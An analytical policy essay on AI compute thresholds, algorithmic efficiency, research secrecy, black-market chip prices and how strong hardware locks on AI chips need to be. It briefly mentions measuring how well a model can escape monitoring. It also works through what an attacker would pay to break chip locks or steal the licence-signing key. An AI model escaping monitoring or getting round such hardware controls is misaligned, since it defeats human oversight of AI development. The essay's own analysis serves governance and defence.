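There are reasons not to take off the full amount. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed. An outsider may therefore need far more compute for the same result. "Most" models also may not include the strongest. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP. He also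 suspects that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's own compute total understates what an actor starting from nothing would need, just as distillation makes a follower look more efficient than it is.

### Which way to move the line

The simplest response is to update the threshold. The AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as possible reasons (European Commission, *Article 51*). It does not specify whether the Commission should raise or lower the thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. Experts including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for companies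 to rebut the presumption. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update.

Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower the threshold instead. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. A law meant for the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold as the field grows, but a law against a fixed danger has to lower it as methods improve.

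Sacks objects that 10^25 is about 100 times below the frontier and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first point, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is less than ten times above the proposed line. On the second, the proposal in Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) lists the developers that currently qualify as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

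Sacks expects a bill Anthropic drafted, which covers only companies above certain financial limits, to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That could happen if many more companies grow past those limits. But the limits cover too little when the danger is a fixed capability, because they exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Such companies will become more common as that capability takes less compute to reach.

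McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. But a company with $500 million in revenue can afford compliance more easily than a start-up hoping to compete with it, so the proposal is not purely a sacrifice.

Lowering the threshold can work only for a while. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^23 in 4.2 years to keep covering it. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, 100 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP in a month, at a cost of about $144,000 if each chip costs $2 per hour. A threshold that low would apply to university groups and ordinary companies, and no inspectorate could expect to find every cluster of 100 chips.

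### Judging models by what they can do

Regulators could instead look at capability directly, as the AI Act already allows. Compute only creates a presumption under the Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can also classify a model after technical evaluation, or designate one with equivalent capabilities on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as the FLOP needed for dangerous models falls.

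The difficulty is that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. It knows beforehand whether a large training run will cross a compute threshold, because it has to reserve the chips well in advance. Pilz and colleagues warn that capabilities may emerge abruptly and that testers may miss some of them until a model is in wide use. Anthropic acknowledges that independent testing is also immature. It proposes that developers test their own models at first and bring in at least one outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

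A possible compromise is a limit on pretraining loss, meaning a model's loss after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods let a developer reach such a limit with less compute, but they don't weaken it as they weaken a compute threshold, because the limit stays at the same loss.

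Reinforcement learning does weaken a limit on pretraining loss, because it makes a model more capable without changing that loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores came from different test set-ups. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. He would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

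These rules apply to developers that regulators can identify. An actor that trains in secret on smuggled chips will not submit its model for evaluation, so a government worried about such an actor has to make the actor wait longer for the capability or prepare for it to succeed.

### Slowing the research or hiding the results

Governments could lengthen the wait by slowing algorithmic research or by keeping its results from spreading. Slower research reduces a. If the rate of progress halves, so that requirements fall 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, the wait for N = 100 doubles from 2.6 years to 5.1. Secrecy leaves a unchanged but makes the actor learn each method late. If the actor learns every method six months late, it waits six months longer, however far behind it started.

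Pilz and colleagues mention moratoria on specific areas of research as a last resort against intolerably dangerous models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Barnett's survey suggests that researchers could have made about half of past discoveries with eight H100s, so inspectors would have to monitor people rather than data centres. The ban would also stop much useful work, because the research that makes a weapon easier to build also lets harmless models need less compute.

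Leading companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues note that methods still spread through leaks, through employees who change companies and through rivals who find the same idea independently. A ban on publication would stop none of these. It would mostly affect developers who still publish, but in 2026 these were mainly Chinese developers, who are outside US jurisdiction.

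Plan A, a proposal for an internationally monitored pause, takes the opposite approach and requires developers to publish their algorithmic advances. According to backslashN's summary of the reasoning, this would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the methods dangerously. backslashN considers Kaplan's disclosure bad news for such agreements, since small, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous much sooner than the planners assumed.

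The waiting-time formula gives how long such an agreement would remain effective. Suppose inspectors might miss a cluster that can spend 10^24 FLOP on a training run. If training runs become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, the agreement would remain effective for 2.6 to 4.2 years across the two main rates, or 1.3 to 2.1 years if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

Nesov replies to backslashN that the answer depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3. A secret project with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0. Both numbers are guesses, but the point is sound. Kaplan's disclosure covers most of one company's models, and an agreement might only need to prevent models stronger than any of them. A pause on large training runs would probably also slow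 the progress that comes from using methods at ever larger scales, which would keep the agreement effective for longer.

### Using the wait for defence

The developer with the most compute usually reaches a dangerous capability first, so it can use the time before others follow to build defences. An actor with a thousandth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would follow 6.3 years later at the threefold rate and 3.9 years later at the sixfold rate, unless someone publishes or steals a model that has the capability. A rival state may be only a factor of ten behind in compute, which would leave the leader 2.1 or 1.3 years.

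Computer security is the most promising case. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web. If software makers fix such flaws before weaker models can find them, an attacker who later trains an equally capable model will find fewer left. But someone must review and fix the flaws once they are found, and Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as it does now and process each one in under seven days. Defensive systems may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which Pilz and colleagues count as a risk. A leader would struggle to rely on its best model for defence if it couldn't control that model.

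Where defence works, the threshold is no longer fixed. Suppose that better defences multiply the compute needed for a successful attack by d every year. The wait becomes

ln(N) / (ln(a) − ln(d))

With N at 100, a at 6 and d at 2, the attacker waits 4.2 years instead of 2.6. If d equals a, the attacker never succeeds by waiting, because the defenders gain as much from each new method as the attacker does. To catch up, it would need an efficiency gain the defenders lack, or more chips. Shared efficiency does not replace ungoverned compute in this case, because success depends on the attacker's capability relative to the defenders'.

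Biology looks much less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A pathogen also spreads and evolves without further effort from the attacker, so a defender who is slightly late may face a far larger problem. Better models may therefore do little to raise d, leaving the threshold for a biological weapon closer to fixed.

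Other protections do not depend on having the better model. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are, which makes a model's advice harder to act on. Reusable respirators, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air reduce the harm from an outbreak whatever its source. Anthropic recommends all of these and warns that the most important take years to build and nobody can set them up in a crisis. If N is 100 when the work starts, a four-year programme would finish just in time at the threefold rate and 17 months late at the sixfold rate.

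## The cost of efficiency research compared with the cost of breaking a chip

Building those defences takes years, and in the meantime a government that wants locks on chips has to decide how strong to make them. According to the efficiency argument, no attacker will pay more to break a chip than to get the same effect from research. Testing that claim requires a price for efficiency that can be compared with the price of a chip.

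### The price of a chip-equivalent

Suppose a developer with C chips spends K dollars on research that raises its efficiency multiplier from 1 to m. Its chips now do what mC chips did before, so the research has added the effect of (m − 1)C chips. Each of these chip-equivalents has cost

K / ((m − 1)C)

Suppose a hypothetical research programme costs $300 million and makes training 1.5 times as efficient. A developer with 20,000 chips gains the equivalent of 10,000 more, at $30,000 each. A developer with 1,000 chips gains the equivalent of 500 more, at $600,000 each. A group with no chips gains nothing however much it spends on research, because the research only increases what existing chips can do.

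In practice the difference is probably larger, because many methods help less in small training runs. If the smaller developer gets only a factor of 1.2 from the same work, it pays $1.5 million per chip-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips, so the same programme would cost it about $350 per chip-equivalent.

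Copying a published method is much cheaper than discovering one. If copying costs $10 million, the developer with 1,000 chips pays $20,000 per chip-equivalent instead of $600,000. Its rivals can copy the method too, so the lower price doesn't help it overtake them.

How much followers save is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reason that a company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so should put a larger share of its research and development compute into final training runs. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 10 percent at OpenAI, as they expected, but only 12 percent at Z.AI. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle the question.

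### Black-market prices and research budgets

Chip prices in China have changed so fast that any comparison needs a date. Around the end of 2025, a server built on Nvidia's B300 chips cost 4 million yuan (about $590,000) on the black market. *輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026) cites dealers interviewed by the Financial Times, who said the price had more than doubled by June 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million on 9 November. Later that month, vendors in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for an eight-chip server, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026). The same server sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. That is roughly $400,000 per chip in Shenzhen and $70,000 in the United States.

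Most of this increase came before the November rule on remote access. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers abroad then offered thousands of B300s. This made chips easier to find abroad, but they stayed very expensive in Shenzhen, which makes smuggling more profitable for anyone who can still manage it. These prices also suggest that better methods have done little to satisfy Chinese demand.

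Research budgets are harder to observe, but MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed theirs when they listed in Hong Kong. Over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development and Z.AI spent $216 million. The hypothetical $300 million programme would have exceeded either company's annual budget for research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

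Without its final training runs, Z.AI's figure falls to about $189 million, a rough stand-in for K that leaves out salaries but includes work with other aims, such as generating training data. At $2 per GPU-hour, the full $216 million would keep about 12,300 H800-class chips running for a year. If the research made those chips 1.5 times as efficient, each chip-equivalent gained cost about $31,000. If it made them only 1.2 times as efficient, each cost about $77,000. Nobody outside the company knows which is closer. Barnett lists measuring each method's benefit against the compute used on it as a task for future research.

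A B300 is a much better chip than an H800. It rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, 3.6 times the $2 assumed here for an H800, so a $400,000 B300 costs around $111,000 for each H800's worth of computing. For a company of Z.AI's size, research looks cheaper than the black market even with the smaller gain.

This comparison ignores how long the research gain and the chip each last. If the field's methods improve threefold a year and other researchers would have found the same 1.5-fold gain, Z.AI could have used it for free about 4.4 months later. On those assumptions, it paid $31,000 for the equivalent of one chip for those months, or $83,000 a year. A smuggled chip that lasts five years costs about $22,000 a year for each H800's worth of compute, before electricity and legal risk, so research costs nearly four times as much. Research is cheaper only if the method stays ahead of the field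 for more than about 17 months, which is a long time in AI.

### The least-cost mix

A developer can also combine research with evasion. Suppose it wants a fixed amount of effective compute, x = hC. Ungoverned chips cost p each, and raising the multiplier to h costs K(h). It needs x/h chips, so its total cost is

px/h + K(h)

Raising h by a small amount saves px/h² on chips for each unit of improvement, and costs K'(h), the price of a further unit of improvement at that point. The cheapest mix is the one at which the two are equal:

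h²K'(h) = px

Suppose each increase of 1 in h costs $600 million, so that a 1.5-fold gain costs $300 million, as before. The developer starts with no chips and wants the same effect as 60,000 chips running the old method.

| Price of an ungoverned chip | Best h | Chips bought | Spent on research | Spent on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 2 | 30,000 | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $90,000 | 3 | 20,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
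| $360,000 | 6 | 10,000 | $3.0 billion | $3.6 billion |

Making evasion more expensive leads to more research, as Brookings argued. When the price of a chip rises ninefold, research spending rises fivefold. But the developer still buys a third as many chips as before and spends three times as much on them in total.

Chips that the developer already owns make a great difference. They don't change the best h as long as it still has to buy some, because it has already paid for the ones it has. But they reduce the number it must buy, and at a high enough price it stops buying altogether and closes the rest of the gap by research. If S is the number of chips it owns, that price is

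K'(x/S) × x/S²

The developer in the example stops buying at $57,600 per chip if it has 25,000 chips, but if it has only 5,000, it keeps buying until the price reaches $1.44 million per chip, which is 25 times as high.

Assuming a constant cost per unit of improvement favors research. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes an exponent of 0.14 for the returns to spending on software research, so doubling the money speeds up progress by only 10 percent. At that exponent, a developer would have to spend about 140 times as much to get a 2.25-fold gain in the time a 1.5-fold gain would otherwise take. At the model's upper value for the exponent, 1, twice the money would be enough. The more steeply the cost of research rises, the more a developer has to rely on chips for further gains.

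### How strong the lock should be

Makers of smart cards have long balanced the cost of security against the cost of an attack. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) describes a secure chip as one free of unacceptable risk, rather than all risk, and counts a chip as extremely secure if breaking it would cost hundreds of millions of euros. That standard is too low for AI chips, because 10,000 B300s would sell for $4 billion at the prices asked in Shenzhen.

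Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a lock made of thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit stops some essential operation unless it has received a recent licence, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip, and then start again on the next chip. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which works out at no more than $100,000 per chip. (Ansari thinks the space that the design allows for each circuit looks tight once engineers add the necessary protections.)

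A hypothetical attacker can be used to test whether $100,000 is enough. It owns 5,000 chips and wants the effect of 60,000 chips under today's methods. Reaching that goal is worth $1 billion to it, but only if it happens immediately. The attacker can legally buy governed chips for $70,000 each. It does no research of its own, so h here includes only published gains, which it gets whether or not it breaks any locks.

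| Published h | Chips still needed | Most it would pay per unlocked chip | What the lock must cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,000 | $18,000 | Nothing, since the chips alone cost too much |
| 3 | 15,000 | $67,000 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 6 | 5,000 | $200,000 | More than $130,000 |
| 8 | 2,500 | $400,000 | More than $330,000 |
| 12 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing, since it has enough chips |

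The second column falls because the designer should subtract published gains from the attacker's needs. But those gains also let each freed chip do more and cover a larger share of the attacker's shortfall, so the third column rises. Until the attacker's own chips are enough, a designer who weakens the lock because methods have improved is adjusting it in the wrong direction. At threefold progress a year, the lock has no effect on this attacker for the first year, matters for about the next 15 months, and is irrelevant after that.

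An attacker without a deadline would pay less to break the locks. At h = 8, it could instead wait 4.4 months for published methods to reach 12, so it would pay only what saving those months is worth to it.

The attacker's other options limit how high the target needs to be. If it can buy an unlocked chip in Shenzhen for $400,000, it will not pay more than $330,000 to break a governed one that cost $70,000. That limit is still more than three times the figure implied by Petrie's threat model. It would probably rise once all new chips had locks, because smugglers could then get unlocked chips only from old stocks and factories outside the scheme. Old chips are already becoming more expensive. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) reported in June that the price of servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled to as much as $82,000.

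The cost of the attacker's own research may also limit what it would pay to break a chip, and the efficiency argument depends on this limit. At the $600 million per unit assumed earlier, an attacker with 5,000 chips would replace its last broken chip with research only if that chip cost more than $1.44 million, which is too high to be a useful limit. For an attacker with 25,000 chips and the same goal, the limit is $57,600. That is less than the price of a legal chip, so the designer needs no lock against this attacker. The argument therefore holds for a developer with many chips and a modest, fixed goal, but developers with many chips usually want the best model they can get, and groups with modest goals usually have few chips.

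All of these figures are based on the attacker paying separately for each chip it breaks. If it stole the key that signs the licences, it would pay once and could then unlock any number of chips. Needing fewer chips would then save it nothing, so the designer would have to compare the cost of the theft with the total value of the attacker's goal.

A lock in a chip's silicon cannot be strengthened after the chip leaves the factory, so the designer has to plan for the most dangerous point in the chip's working life and make a new estimate for each generation as prices and methods change. The designer should also check for new attackers each time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework published by RAND, Sytsma (2026) shows that more actors have reason to want a capability as it becomes cheaper to acquire, and recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the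 number of actors increases. Locks have this advantage because the manufacturer pays per chip, not per attacker.

### Whether anyone can price research in advance

Past research gives good reason to doubt that we can usefully estimate the cost of a discovery nobody has made yet. Economists measure the returns to research by how much faster a technology improves when research effort grows faster, and Cunningham and colleagues apply this approach to AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimated these returns in several areas of software and got very wide ranges. For research on how efficiently reinforcement learning systems learn from experience, the 90 percent interval ran from 0.46 to 3.67.

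If the returns are r, a 1.5-fold improvement requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/r). Researchers would have to add 12 percent to all the work the field has done if r is at the top of that interval, and 142 percent if it is at the bottom. An error of that size could easily reverse the comparison between research and smuggling for a company like Z.AI.

It would not reverse the comparison between large and small holders of chips. The same programme costs 20 times as much per chip-equivalent for a developer with 1,000 chips as for one with 20,000, and 1,700 times as much as for OpenAI. Buyers can also make decisions when prices are uncertain, as they had to when the black-market price of a B300 server rose more than fivefold in a year.

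Uncertainty about whether research will succeed also affects how strong the lock should be. Suppose the $300 million programme has an even chance of producing the 1.5-fold gain and otherwise produces nothing. The expected price for a developer with 20,000 chips then rises from $30,000 to $60,000 per chip-equivalent. If the programme fails, the developer has lost its money and still lacks the equivalent of 10,000 chips, so breaking a lock is worth as much to it as before. A designer can allow for gains that researchers have already published, but the lock has to be strong enough to stop an attacker whose own research has failed.
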